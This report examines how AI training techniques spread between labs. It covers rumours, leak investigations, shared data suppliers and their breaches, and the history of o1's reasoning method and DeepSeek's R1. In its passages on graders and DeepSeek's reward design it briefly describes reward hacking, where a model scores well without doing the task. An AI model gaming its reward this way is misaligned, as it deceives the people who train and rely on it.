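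Suppose an experiment costs $10 million and a success is worth $40 million. A lab thinks the experiment has a 10% chance of success, so it would lose $6 million on average, and the lab doesn't run it. Then the lab hears that a rival has made the method work. Half of such rumours are true, and if this one is baseless, the lab's chance is still 10%. The table gives the expected profit or loss in three cases that all start from a 10% chance.

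| Chance the method can work | Chance the lab can do it, if so | No rumour | Rumour right half the time | Certain news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 80% | −$6m | +$8m | +$22m |
| 25% | 40% | −$6m | $0 | +$6m |
| 50% | 20% | −$6m | −$4m | −$2m |

In the top row, the idea seemed far-fetched but is easy to carry out. The rumour raises the lab's chance of success from 10% to 45%, which makes the experiment worth running, and it would still be worth running if only a little over a fifth of such rumours were true. In the bottom row, which is Branwen's case, the lab already thought the idea might well work but didn't know how to do it. Even knowing for certain that the rumour is true doesn't make that experiment worth running.

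A rumour with only a 50% chance of being true can be worth $8 million to a lab if the claim seemed unlikely beforehand, because 50% is then a big change. This is different from a source that answers yes-or-no questions correctly half the time, which is useless. The lab will still waste $10 million fairly often, and it has to judge the reliability of its sources honestly. If it treats an anonymous investor's post about R2 like a report from several insiders, it will lose money.

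The GPT-4 leak probably belongs somewhere in the middle. Developers already knew about mixture-of-experts, but not whether it was worth the trouble in a leading model. The leak nearly settled that question, yet most developers still needed months or longer to act on it. Reasoning models are harder for Branwen's side to explain, since Bob McGrew says several labs had them within a few months of OpenAI. But by then competitors could study o1 itself, which gave them much more to go on than a rumour.

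### How labs respond

In April 2024 OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking information, The Information reported, citing one person with knowledge of the matter. Both had worked on safety, and Izmailov was by then working on reasoning. It was not clear what either was supposed to have leaked.

Aschenbrenner told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the alleged leak was a brainstorming document about safety and security, which he had shared with three outside researchers for feedback. He said he had first removed a reference to a future computing cluster, and that colleagues shared safety ideas in this way all the time. By his account, when he asked what was confidential, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can, by 2027 or 2028.

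He believes that a memo he wrote also counted heavily against him. In it, he argued that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its weights and methods, and he sent it to members of the board after a security incident. OpenAI gave him a formal warning for this, and he says it later told him that the warning was why it fired him instead of warning him again. OpenAI says that it appreciated his concerns but that "this did not lead to his separation", according to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024).

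Aschenbrenner's account doesn't involve a training technique, so the case is poor evidence of how often techniques leak, but it could still have made his former colleagues more careful. He says OpenAI went through all his digital files from his time there and brought up a months-old private message. He also gave up nearly $1 million in shares rather than sign a nondisclosure agreement, which most people would find hard to do.

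In October 2026, OpenAI parted ways with three more researchers over what CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026) describes as breaches of its protocols. The company has also reportedly automated part of its search for leakers. When a news article about its internal affairs appears, the security team gives the text to a special version of ChatGPT that can read company documents, Slack messages and emails. The system looks for files or channels containing the same information and lists who had access, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*. It is unclear whether this has caught anyone.

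A search like this should work best when few people have seen a document. If 2,000 people know a technique, the search produces 2,000 suspects, and it can't detect a conversation at a party. It would also have been of limited use against the GPT-4 leak, because Hotz, Chintala and Parakhin all worked for other companies.

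## What can shared suppliers and contractors carry from one lab to another?

A lab that buys training material has to tell the supplier what to make, and the supplier often works for the lab's competitors too. Suppliers mostly learn which abilities a lab is working on and how it judges success, not its training code or settings. The best-documented exposures involved instructions and data, and there is no public evidence that a rival used either. Suppliers probably do more to make labs alike by legally selling the same products and expertise to several of them than through such exposures.

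### What a supplier can learn from an order

Data-labelling companies such as Scale AI, Surge and Mercor hire people to write example answers and grade a model's attempts. The work used to be simple, such as tagging images, but labs now want annotations from doctors, lawyers and software engineers. A single annotation can cost up to $100, according to a Reuters report carried by Ada Derana, *Google, Scale AI’s largest customer, plans split after Meta deal* (2025).

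Labs also buy reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated workplaces where a model can practise. Barber and Denain, who gathered input from 18 people in the industry for an Epoch AI newsletter, give the example of a copy of a spreadsheet program. Each task in it has an instruction, such as making a table of revenue by region, and a grader that scores the result.

When a lab orders tasks from a supplier, such as 10,000 accounting tasks, the specification can reveal which ability the lab wants to improve, often before any of its products have it. AI News' *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After Data Breach* (2026), which reprints a WIRED report, says that Meta had a project at Mercor called Chordus, which taught models to check their answers against several internet sources. A competitor who heard only that one-sentence description would know one of Meta's priorities, though not whether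 the training worked.

A supplier can get a clue to a lab's training method from what the lab orders. A lab that wants complete worked solutions is probably planning supervised fine-tuning, while one that wants only problems and automatic graders is more likely planning reinforcement learning. But suppliers can guess wrong. One founder told Barber and Denain that it would be "pretty hard to answer" how much customers used the company's environments for each purpose.

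The grading guide is closer to the method itself, because in reinforcement learning the grader determines what earns a reward. For the accounting tasks, it would list what a good set of accounts must contain and how much each part counts. It might also include rules against reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the task, for example by looking up the solution. Closing these loopholes takes many rounds of revision, so a competitor who obtained a finished guide could avoid repeating some of the failed attempts behind it.

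The supplier can also infer the lab's priorities and budget from the size of the order. Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, so a lab that orders 10,000 accounting tasks would spend $2 million to $20 million on them, and clearly cares about accounting. Mechanize, which builds environments, estimates that labs also spend about $2,400 on computing for each task they train on. Computing for this order would therefore cost about $24 million, which gives the supplier a rough idea of the training budget.

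Labs also specify how hard the tasks should be. A model learns nothing from tasks it always or never solves, so a lab might ask for tasks that its current model solves at least once in 64 attempts. A supplier that has to meet this target learns how good an unreleased model is at, for example, accounting. If the lab later orders more tasks, the supplier also learns what the model still can't do. *America Must Protect Its Training Data* (Dagher, 2026) describes this pattern of repeat orders.

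From this, the supplier learns part of the idea and some know-how about grading, but very little of the implementation. It doesn't learn which reinforcement learning algorithm the lab uses, how the lab mixes these tasks with other data, or how the lab keeps thousands of chips busy.

### Evaluators, cloud providers and rivals' own tools

Outside evaluators often test models before release, and labs share these evaluators too. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that all three labs used the same testing vendor. An evaluator can usually observe what a model does without learning how the lab trained it, so it can more easily reveal that something works than explain how.

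Axios notes that rival labs also rely on the same cloud providers and buy one another's services. A cloud provider knows how many chips a customer rents and for how long, and its engineers may learn more when they help fix a fault. Google and Microsoft both sell cloud computing and develop their own models, so a lab may rent from a competitor. Chip companies need to know what kinds of models their customers plan to run. Jensen Huang's remark about GPT-4's size may be an example of a chip supplier disclosing a customer's design.

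A lab's data can also be at risk through companies it has never dealt with. In October 2026 criminals twice stole data from Fireworks, which provides AI systems to more than 10,000 customers. In the second attack they got in through another company's cloud, where Fireworks kept its development machines, and reached datasets and "other AI-related data", according to *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026). Notion, one of the affected customers, makes workplace software rather than frontier models.

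Engineers who use a competitor's coding assistant send it parts of their own code, which could include the implementation of an unpublished technique. Contracts usually limit what the AI company may do with the code, but The Information has reported that Nvidia, Palantir and Booz Allen still restrict their use of Anthropic over fears about data. No public case appears to show a lab learning a rival's technique this way, though an outsider would have trouble detecting one.

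### Scale AI's customers and its open documents

In June 2025 Meta agreed to pay $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. Scale was working for several of Meta's competitors, which often gave it proprietary data and prototype products. Five people told Reuters that these companies feared exposing their research priorities and plans to Meta. Google, Scale's largest customer, had spent about $150 million there in 2024 and planned to spend $200 million in 2025, but now prepared to leave. Microsoft was also backing away, and xAI was looking to leave.

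These reactions show that customers thought Scale knew something worth protecting, but they don't show that Meta obtained it. Some customers also had other reasons to leave. Google had been trying to spread its work among more suppliers for over a year. OpenAI's chief financial officer said just after the deal that the company would keep working with Scale. Days later, a spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI was phasing Scale out, but said it had started before the deal because it needed more specialised expertise (Metz, 2025, *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal*).

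*RL Environments and RL for Science*, a SemiAnalysis article by Kourabi and Patel (2026), reports that some of Scale's staff joined Meta's superintelligence group, mostly in leadership, safety and evaluation. They presumably remembered what Scale's other customers had ordered, but there is no public evidence that Meta used a competitor's method as a result.

Business Insider reported, also in June 2025, that Scale kept instructions for Google, Meta and xAI projects in online documents that anyone with the link could open. Its reporters saw thousands of pages. Google manuals marked confidential described weaknesses in the company's chatbot, then called Bard, and how contractors should fix them. The xAI material included about 700 conversation prompts, and Meta's included recordings of good and bad speech.

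These documents contained data, instructions and grading standards, but apparently no training code or algorithms. A rival could have learned what Google thought was wrong with Bard and what it considered a better answer. Scale said it was investigating and had stopped users from sharing documents publicly. No rival is known to have used these documents, though people could have read them unnoticed.

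### The Mercor breach

The customers who left Scale still shared suppliers. OpenAI was already relying more on newer ones such as Mercor, which also worked for Anthropic, Google and Meta. In March 2026 Mercor was one of many victims of an attack in which hackers tampered with two versions of LiteLLM, a widely used open-source tool for connecting software to AI models. Mercor confirmed on 31 March that the attack had affected its systems.

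Someone using the name of Lapsus$, a well-known hacking group, then offered to sell alleged Mercor data: a database of more than 200 gigabytes, nearly a terabyte of source code, and three terabytes of video and other information. Security researchers doubted that the original Lapsus$ was involved, and the amounts come from the seller, who had a reason to exaggerate. The exposed information included contractors' biometric data and screenshots of their computers, according to OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026). The screenshots could matter to a rival because they may show a lab's instructions or grading guide.

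Press accounts differed on how serious the breach was for the labs. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) suggested that it might have exposed the methods behind leading models. WIRED considered it unclear whether the data would meaningfully help a competitor. OpenAI was investigating whether hackers had reached its proprietary training data. Mercor probably held many tasks, answers and instructions, but it had little reason to hold a lab's training code, so the source code on sale was presumably Mercor's own.

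No rival lab is known to have bought or used the data. An established company would take a large legal risk by buying it from criminals, and would then have to search about four terabytes for anything useful.

Meta paused all its work with Mercor indefinitely, while OpenAI kept its projects going during its investigation. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reports that by July Mercor had lost Meta's business because of the breach, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were still customers. Mercor was in talks to raise money at a $20 billion valuation, double that of the previous October. The remaining labs may have decided that they had lost little or found Mercor hard to replace.

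Contractors brought at least seven class actions against Mercor. One suit alleges that Mercor monitored contractors' computers, shared the data with clients, and trained clients' models on material that other companies might own, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre. If that last claim is true, other companies' secrets could also leak to Mercor's clients without the clients asking for them. Mercor strongly disputes the lawsuits' claims.

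### Leaks, expertise and identical products

A supplier can make two labs more alike by leaking one lab's secret to the other, by selling both what it has learned from its work, or by selling both the same product. Only a leak involves a breach of confidence.

A contractor who worked with one lab's grading guide might leak its rules by reusing them on a competitor's project. The contractor workforce is large. The Mercor breach affected more than 40,000 people, about eight times the staff of OpenAI or Anthropic. Contractors don't own shares in the labs, so they have less to lose from a leak than employees do. But each contractor usually sees only a small part of one project, often under a code name.

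Subcontracting adds still more people, and a lab may not know who has read its instructions. Huxiu's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026), an article about China's data market, describes orders worth 5 million yuan (about $700,000) passing through several layers of subcontractors until the price falls to between 1.5 and 3 yuan per item. It also accuses some suppliers of stealing data.

Suppliers can also spread expertise between labs, though less visibly. In Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, Mercor's chief executive says the company's first big project was deep research, which he calls perhaps the first prominent agent trained by reinforcement learning. Mercor then expanded its work with all the frontier labs. Its later customers could have benefited from what its staff had learned even if Mercor passed on nothing confidential.

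Labs sometimes teach their suppliers directly. According to Kourabi and Patel, Anthropic is often the first customer of new environment companies and in some cases gives them tips on building environments. If such a company later works for OpenAI, its staff will still know how to build a good environment. The line between their general skill and Anthropic's secrets is as unclear as it is for a researcher who changes jobs.

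How far this expertise spreads depends on how many labs a supplier serves. Dagher cites an industry count in which four American companies hold more than 75% of the training data market. Such large suppliers can take lessons from one lab to several others. Most environment start-ups have fewer than 20 employees and only one to three customers, so they can carry lessons to far fewer labs.

When two labs buy the same environment, both their models get better at the same work, even if no secret passes between the labs. According to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026), Mercor reports in a guide to its services that training one of Alibaba's Qwen models on 1,928 tasks raised its score on a separate test from 16% to 27%. At the usual prices, the tasks would cost between $0.4 million and $3.9 million. Mercor had an interest in publishing a good result,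 but if the figures are typical, a lab can buy a substantial improvement without knowing how its rivals train.

This may explain part of Chinese labs' progress. Kourabi and Patel believe that Surge sold environments to Moonshot and Z.ai, and that these "played a huge part" in improving two of the labs' models. Dagher and EconoTimes repeat this without adding independent evidence. The news outlet ChinaTalk has since linked nine American companies to work for Chinese labs, though the evidence and the type of work varied.

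Куликова's *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor* reports that Mercor's chief executive has confirmed the company has Chinese clients. He says they bring in less than 1% of its revenue and denies that Mercor helps anyone copy OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. His critics include the founders of Micro1 and Scale AI, which compete with Mercor. Osawa's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that the company plans to open an Asian office and win more clients there, including Chinese developers.

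A standard product can still contain some know-how. Forbes reports that ready-made data may reduce the time Chinese labs spend testing training approaches. A lab that buys a well-tested environment gets a grader whose flaws were fixed after earlier models exploited them, even if the lab is never told what those flaws were.

Shared products also make it harder to judge from outside whether a technique has spread. According to Huxiu, some Chinese data companies sell "sprint packs" from the same source to model developers, who use them to raise their benchmark scores. Two labs that buy these packs could suddenly get similar scores even if their training methods are quite different.

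### How labs limit what suppliers learn

Labs can restrict suppliers by contract, for example with confidentiality agreements and separate teams for each client. They can also pay a supplier not to sell the same environment to anyone else. Two founders independently told Barber and Denain that exclusive deals cost about four to five times as much as non-exclusive ones. The premium presumably covers the supplier's lost sales, so it is a hint that popular environments would otherwise go to several labs.

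Exclusivity raises a lab's total cost by a smaller proportion than it raises the price of the tasks, because the lab also has to pay for computing. Suppose a lab buys 10,000 tasks at $400 each. They cost $4 million if the supplier can resell them, and $20 million if exclusivity costs five times as much. With another $24 million for computing, the total rises from $28 million to $44 million, or by 57%. Exclusivity keeps the tasks from competitors, but the supplier's staff keep the experience they gained by making them.

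A lab can also split the work so that no supplier sees all of it. Kourabi and Patel think Anthropic uses more than a dozen environment companies, though they suggest it does so mainly to lower prices. Managing that many suppliers takes extra work. They believe Anthropic has built a platform to manage them and requires most of them to follow specific technical frameworks.

Splitting an order among several suppliers protects some secrets and endangers others. Suppose each supplier has a 10% chance of leaking in a given year, independently of the rest. If one supplier has the whole order, there is a 10% chance that all of it leaks. With 12 suppliers, the chance of at least one leak rises to 72%, but each leak exposes only a twelfth of the order. The average amount of information leaked is the same, so splitting helps only if the complete order is worth more than the sum of its parts. If all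 12 suppliers need to know a secret, such as a clever grading rule, splitting raises the chance that it leaks from 10% to 72%.

Some labs instead keep the environments in-house and ask suppliers only for examples of reasoning that fit a specification, according to seanzcai's *An AI Bubble is a human data problem*. The supplier then sees less of how the examples and environments fit together. The higher levels of protection in Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' framework likewise include dividing information among suppliers.

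Labs can also produce human data themselves. OpenAI is building its own team to do this, and xAI has advertised for "AI tutors" since it launched. Confidentiality is one reason, but labs also save the supplier's margin and may know more than any supplier about subjects such as AI research. Staffing is the main difficulty, because a large supplier can assemble hundreds of specialists faster than a lab could hire them. People in the industry find managing specialists and checking their work harder than recruiting them. A lab that needs help with recruitment may still use a shared supplier, since Mercor also sells technology for finding and vetting candidates.

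## How long did the method behind reasoning models stay private?

OpenAI kept the method behind o1, its first reasoning model, private for about ten months or longer, even though the press reported on the project at least twice in that time. After OpenAI released an early version, o1-preview, in September 2024, DeepSeek took about two months to show a comparable model, Google about three and Anthropic about five. Few other important techniques have such clear dates. They suggest that rivals learned little of the method through rumours and personal contacts, and much more once they could see the product work.

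### How the method works

The method is reinforcement learning on questions whose answers a computer can check. OpenAI didn't publish its version when it released o1, so the clearest description is in DeepSeek's paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The model answers the same question several times, writing out a chain of thought each time. A program gives each attempt a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is not, ignoring the chain of thought. Software then adjusts the model's weights to make the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely. This repeats thousands of times with new questions.

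DeepSeek sets the size of each adjustment with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which takes an attempt's reward, subtracts the group's average reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. DeepSeek's model made a group of 16 attempts at each question. If four are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one is right, that answer scores +3.87, because a rare success is more informative. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every attempt equals the average, so the model learns nothing from the question.

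A model can pick up habits this way that nobody taught it. Suppose it checks its work in one attempt out of ten, and gets the right answer 60% of the time when it checks and 20% when it doesn't. Its overall success rate is 24%, so attempts with checking score +0.84 on average and the others −0.09, and training makes checking more common. Something like this seems to have happened with DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which used words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" five to seven times as often by the end of its training run. The model had seen no human-written examples of long reasoning in this stage, and its score on the 2024 AIME, a maths contest for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

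*DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) published GRPO in February 2024, seven months before o1. GRPO raised a small model's score on a maths benchmark from 46.8% to 51.7%, which was useful but did not amount to a new kind of model. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from a far larger base model for 10,400 steps, letting it write up to 32,768 tokens per answer and later twice that. The word "wait" hardly appeared early in training and became common only after step 8,000, so a lab that stopped at step 3,000 would have missed much of what made the result remarkable.

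A team could also easily have tried the right idea and rejected it because of one setting. DeepSeek compared GRPO with PPO, the older standard algorithm, on a smaller model. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with the setting at its usual default of 0.95, but nearly as well when DeepSeek changed it to 1.0. This fits Gwern Branwen's argument that rivals who knew about Q* had the general idea but lacked the particular version that worked.

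### From Q* to Claude

Jerry Tworek led the work on a reasoning approach that OpenAI staff called Q* and then Strawberry before it became o1, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's former top researcher says Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled*.

| Date | Event | Time from o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Late November 2023 | Press reports on Q* | Almost 10 months before |
| February 2024 | DeepSeek publishes GRPO | 7 months before |
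| July 2024 | Press reports on Strawberry | 2 months before |
| 12 September 2024 | OpenAI releases o1-preview | – |
| 20 November 2024 | DeepSeek previews R1 | 2.3 months after |
| 19 December 2024 | Google releases Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 3.2 months after |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1 and its recipe | 4.3 months after |
| 24 February 2025 | Anthropic releases Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.4 months after |

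The Q* reports came out during OpenAI's leadership crisis in November 2023. Nathan Lambert's *Reverse engineering OpenAI’s o1* quotes their central claim, that a new model could solve certain maths problems "given vast computing resources". OpenAI must have had this result before anyone could leak it, so ten months is a reasonable minimum for how long the method stayed private. If the discovery dates from the summer of 2023, as some readers of the press coverage inferred, the figure is about 14 months.

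That figure covers the whole line of work. Lambert thought that Q* was an early technique for finding good chains of thought by searching through a tree of possible steps, and that OpenAI then spent months making it stable. If the decisive version came only in the spring of 2024, OpenAI kept that version private for about half as long. Outsiders can't tell whether it did, because OpenAI hasn't dated the discovery.

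The time to replication also depends on what counts as a match. DeepSeek's November preview performed about as well as o1-preview, according to *Reasoning Revealed*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. But o1-preview was much weaker than the full o1, whose scores OpenAI had already announced. On the 2024 AIME, o1-preview solved 44.6% of problems at the first attempt and o1 solved 74.4%. DeepSeek passed o1's score only in January, when R1 scored 79.8%, and by then OpenAI had a newer version of o1 that scored 79.2%. *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning* reports that R1 beat o1 on five of 11 benchmarks. If a match means performing as well as the full o1, DeepSeek took 4.3 months. Some of that time may have had nothing to do with the method, because R1 needed a base model that DeepSeek finished only in December.

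Other developers were close behind. Alibaba previewed a reasoning model, QwQ, in November, and another Chinese company, Moonshot, described Kimi k1.5 in January. The 2026 textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* discusses o1, R1 and Kimi k1.5 together as models that learned to reason through large-scale reinforcement learning. For commercial purposes, a rival had replicated o1 if its own method worked about as well, even if that method was very different from OpenAI's.

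### What OpenAI revealed with o1

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the announcement of 12 September, was short on technical detail but told a competitor several useful things:

- OpenAI had used large-scale reinforcement learning, and the model did its thinking in a chain of thought.
- The results kept improving with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think. Two graphs showed this, with computing power on a logarithmic scale.
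- The gains were large in maths, science and programming, where a computer can often check the answer. People did not prefer o1-preview on some ordinary language tasks.
- The model had learned to notice its own mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones and switch to a different approach when it got stuck.

The announcement left out the algorithm, the source of the rewards, the training questions and the size of the model. OpenAI also hid o1's raw chains of thought from users and gave them a summary. Its reasons included "competitive advantage", user experience and the wish to monitor the model's reasoning. Lambert reports that OpenAI warned users who tried to extract the hidden text.

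But OpenAI published the full chain of thought for several example problems. In these examples, the model rambled, wrote "Hmm" and "Wait", and went back over its own steps. OpenAI also charged for the hidden tokens, so customers could count them. Researchers who did so found that o1-preview wrote about 9,100 tokens per AIME problem and 1,500 per problem on an easier maths test. Anyone with an account could therefore learn that the model thought longer about harder problems, and roughly how much longer.

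Outsiders soon had a short list of ways OpenAI might have trained its reasoning model. OpenAI could have had the model make many attempts at each problem and trained it on the successful ones. It could have rewarded each step of the reasoning rather than only the answer, or used a search algorithm to find good chains of reasoning. Or it could have written examples in which a wrong step is followed by a correction. The computer scientist Sasha Rush thought rewards for individual steps were the most likely. Noam Brown of OpenAI gave a further hint when he said that the team had been discussing how to get the model to correct itself, and that the model learned to do so on its own.

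Lambert reasoned that o1 was probably no larger than GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, so its high price had to reflect extra computation on each token. He suspected that o1 wrote several candidates for each step and rated them before continuing, although OpenAI staff had said it was a single model. He also expected an open copy to be harder to build than a copy of ChatGPT had been, and to require expensive reasoning examples written by skilled people.

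DeepSeek's recipe was simpler than most of these guesses. It was closest to the first item on the list, except that the model also learned from its failures. For reasoning tasks, DeepSeek avoided learned reward models, whether for whole answers or single steps, because such models are prone to reward hacking. R1-Zero needed no worked examples from experts. The later stages, which Lambert describes in *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs*, mainly made the model's answers more readable and helpful, and raised its AIME score by only two points.

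So an outsider with every public clue could identify the method's components and still misjudge how to combine them. The clues narrowed the options, but a lab had to run experiments to find out which version worked. This may be why even the fastest rival took two months.

### The O1 Replication Journey

Qin, Li and colleagues (2024), a group based mainly at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, documented their attempt to replicate o1 as they went along. *O1 Replication Journey* describes the first four weeks after o1's release. The group said it aimed to share what it tried, including failures, and not to match o1's performance.

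Qin and colleagues noticed that o1's published reasoning included wrong turns and corrections. They trained a model on the whole path to an answer instead of a clean solution, and called this "journey learning". To make the training examples, they had one model explore many possible steps and another explain why the wrong ones failed, then joined the pieces together. Trained on only 327 of these long examples, the model scored about eight percentage points higher on a maths benchmark than one trained on clean solutions. The researchers thought journey learning was the most important part of o1 that they had decoded.

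They had correctly seen what o1 did but reproduced it differently from DeepSeek. They wrote mistakes and corrections into the training data, while R1-Zero learned to correct itself because doing so led to more right answers. Supervised examples can quickly teach a model the style of reasoning, but they limit what it learns. With reinforcement learning, the model can keep improving as long as the questions are hard enough and the rewards are reliable.

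By late November the group had found a shortcut, distilling OpenAI's o1-mini, a smaller and cheaper model in the o1 series (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2024, *O1 Replication Journey*, part 2). According to *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024), a survey of attempts to reproduce o1, the group recovered long chains of thought by asking o1-mini to expand the summaries it showed. They trained a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model on tens of thousands of examples, and it solved 13 of the 30 AIME problems.

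Huang and colleagues' model solved one more problem than o1-preview, but on a test of 30 problems that difference could easily be luck. It was still well behind o1-mini, the model they copied, which solved 21. They acknowledged this, and wrote that many groups were using distillation without saying so, which gave a misleading picture of how much others had understood. A reader who saw only the scores in late 2024 would have thought that o1's method had spread faster than it had.

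### Why OpenAI misjudged its rivals

The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt says a source he considers credible told him that OpenAI's staff believed other leading companies had already worked out something similar themselves, when those companies were in fact well behind. By this account, OpenAI had been holding on to the improvements for some time, and releasing o1 helped competitors much more than it had expected. Greenblatt concluded that secrecy had worked surprisingly well until then, given the press coverage and, presumably, plenty of private rumours.

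This is second-hand, from one unnamed person, and Greenblatt doesn't say which companies were behind or by how much, but it fits the dates. If researchers at OpenAI and Google were freely exchanging their best methods, OpenAI's staff should have had a fair idea that Google didn't have this one. Their mistake suggests that little information was passing in either direction, although it is harder to learn from gossip that a rival lacks a method than that it has one.

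Greenblatt gave two reasons why others could then copy o1 so quickly. They learned a few important facts from the release, mostly by using the model rather than from the announcement. And before the release, other companies hadn't tried very hard because they weren't sure how good the results were or how much they mattered.

Ten months of secrecy is less surprising than it may seem. OpenAI's list of o1 contributors includes 21 foundational contributors to the reasoning research and seven more people who led it. If only these 28 had known the method, and leaks occurred at an illustrative rate of one per thousand people a year, the chance of keeping it secret for ten months would have been 98%. More people must have known at least part of it, but even with 1,000 insiders the chance would still have been 43%.

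One of the 28, Ilya Sutskever, left OpenAI in May 2024, four months before the release, and founded Safe Superintelligence. So at least one person who knew the work well was outside the company while the method was still private. His start-up didn't release a reasoning model in that period, and there is no public sign that the method reached an established lab through him.

### Which explanation fits the dates?

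Rumours alone don't explain the timing well. Competitors produced no comparable model in the ten months after the reports about Q*, then three of them produced one within six months of o1-preview. Some may have started work in early 2024 because of the rumours and been on course to finish that winter anyway, since a research project of about a year is normal. But if several labs had been that close to success in September, OpenAI's staff would have been roughly right about them, and Greenblatt's source says the staff were wrong.

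The order in which rivals caught up also fits poorly with the idea that the method spread through personal contacts. If friends and recruits had passed it on, Anthropic should have had it before DeepSeek, because Anthropic has much closer ties to OpenAI, but it was the last of the three to release a reasoning model. Release dates are only a rough guide to when a lab could have built a model, and Anthropic may have been using one privately or had other priorities. Even so, DeepSeek's speed needs another explanation.

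The best-known staff moves came too late to explain how the method spread. Shengjia Zhao, one of o1's foundational contributors, joined Meta in mid-2025, months after DeepSeek published its recipe. Less prominent researchers may have moved earlier without attracting attention.

Independent invention is a much stronger explanation, at least for DeepSeek. According to the contribution notes in *DeepSeek-R1*, Junxiao Song proposed GRPO and introduced rule-based rewards for maths, while Peiyi Wang and Daya Guo showed that rewarding only the final answer leads to long chains of thought. All three had also worked on the February 2024 paper. DeepSeek therefore had the algorithm and the people before o1 came out, and was already applying reinforcement learning to maths. Other parts of the idea were public too, as Qin and colleagues note: a 2022 method called STaR already had models improve by generating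 their own explanations.

The notes don't record when Wang and Guo got their result or why they tried the experiment. If they got it before o1's release on 12 September 2024, DeepSeek found the core of the method without help from o1. If they got it in October, the release may well have prompted the experiment.

Distillation would have let a rival catch up without finding the method. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, said in January 2025 that there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, but Fortune (2025) reports that he gave no details. OpenAI also told the *Financial Times* that it had proof, according to Entrepreneur's *OpenAI Says AI Industry Disruptor DeepSeek May Have Copied Its Work*. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, instead credited DeepSeek's own ideas and the open research it had built on.

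According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, DeepSeek later told its paper's peer reviewers that it had not trained R1 on reasoning examples copied from OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that its base model had been trained on web pages containing many answers written by OpenAI's models. To test whether this mattered, DeepSeek also applied its method to a base model released before o1, and that model's reasoning improved too. One reviewer, Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, couldn't be completely sure that DeepSeek had used no OpenAI examples. But other groups had since got strong results with the published method, which suggested to him that DeepSeek wouldn't have needed them.

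Some distillation could have saved DeepSeek time, and nobody outside the company can rule that out. But the recipe also works for people who don't distil, so DeepSeek had a method by January 2025 whether or not it distilled.

This leaves two effects of the release itself, which let competitors study the product and suddenly gave them a strong reason to try. Cost was hardly an obstacle. DeepSeek puts the computing cost of training R1 at $294,000, which adds about 5% to the roughly $6 million spent on the base model. The figure leaves out salaries and early experiments, including a pilot on a smaller model, but any frontier lab could have afforded the same run many times over in early 2024. Palazzolo writes in *OpenAI’s Latest Rivals Are Getting Help From… OpenAI* that developers found it easier to catch up with OpenAI in reasoning than in traditional language models. Competitors seem to have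 lacked the conviction that a long run of reinforcement learning would pay off, and enough guidance to choose the right version.

The dates can't show whether other labs were helped more by believing the method worked or by learning how to build it, because OpenAI gave them evidence for the first and clues to the second on the same day. Its graphs, for example, gave labs a reason to spend more on reinforcement learning and a clue to what to measure. If OpenAI had announced the scores in early 2024 but withheld the model and its sample reasoning, the next few months would have shown how much labs could do with motivation alone. The earlier reports about Q* were too vague to serve as the same test.

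DeepSeek's paper came out too late to explain the first rival models, but it could help explain the last. Anthropic released its model 35 days after DeepSeek published its method, which is very little time to build, train and test a product from scratch but may have been enough to improve one that was nearly ready. The paper was probably the main source for universities and smaller companies. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told Scientific American that almost all reinforcement learning on language models in 2025 might have been inspired by R1 in some way.

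The case therefore counts against the claim that important secrets leak immediately. OpenAI had one of the most valuable techniques of the decade. Dozens of people knew it and the press had its codename, but well-funded competitors still didn't have the technique ten months later. The early leaks revealed that the project existed, but not a usable method.

It also shows how little time a lab may have to profit from a secret once customers can use a product based on it. For ten weeks, OpenAI was the only company offering a model of this kind. It could have stayed ahead for longer by keeping o1 to itself, perhaps using it to speed up its own research, but then it would have earned no revenue from the model. Since OpenAI believed its rivals were about to release the same kind of model, waiting would have looked like giving up its lead.

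## When two labs use the same technique, did it spread or was it found twice?

Two labs can arrive at the same technique without any contact, because their researchers have similar training, read the same papers, use the same chips and see the same next steps. Finding the same technique at both labs is weak evidence that it spread from one to the other. If rivals are likely to invent a technique anyway, a lab that halves its leaks may delay the first rival to get it by only a few weeks. The Chinchilla rule and GPT-3 are two earlier cases where spread and independent invention are hard to tell apart even years later.

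### Why labs think alike

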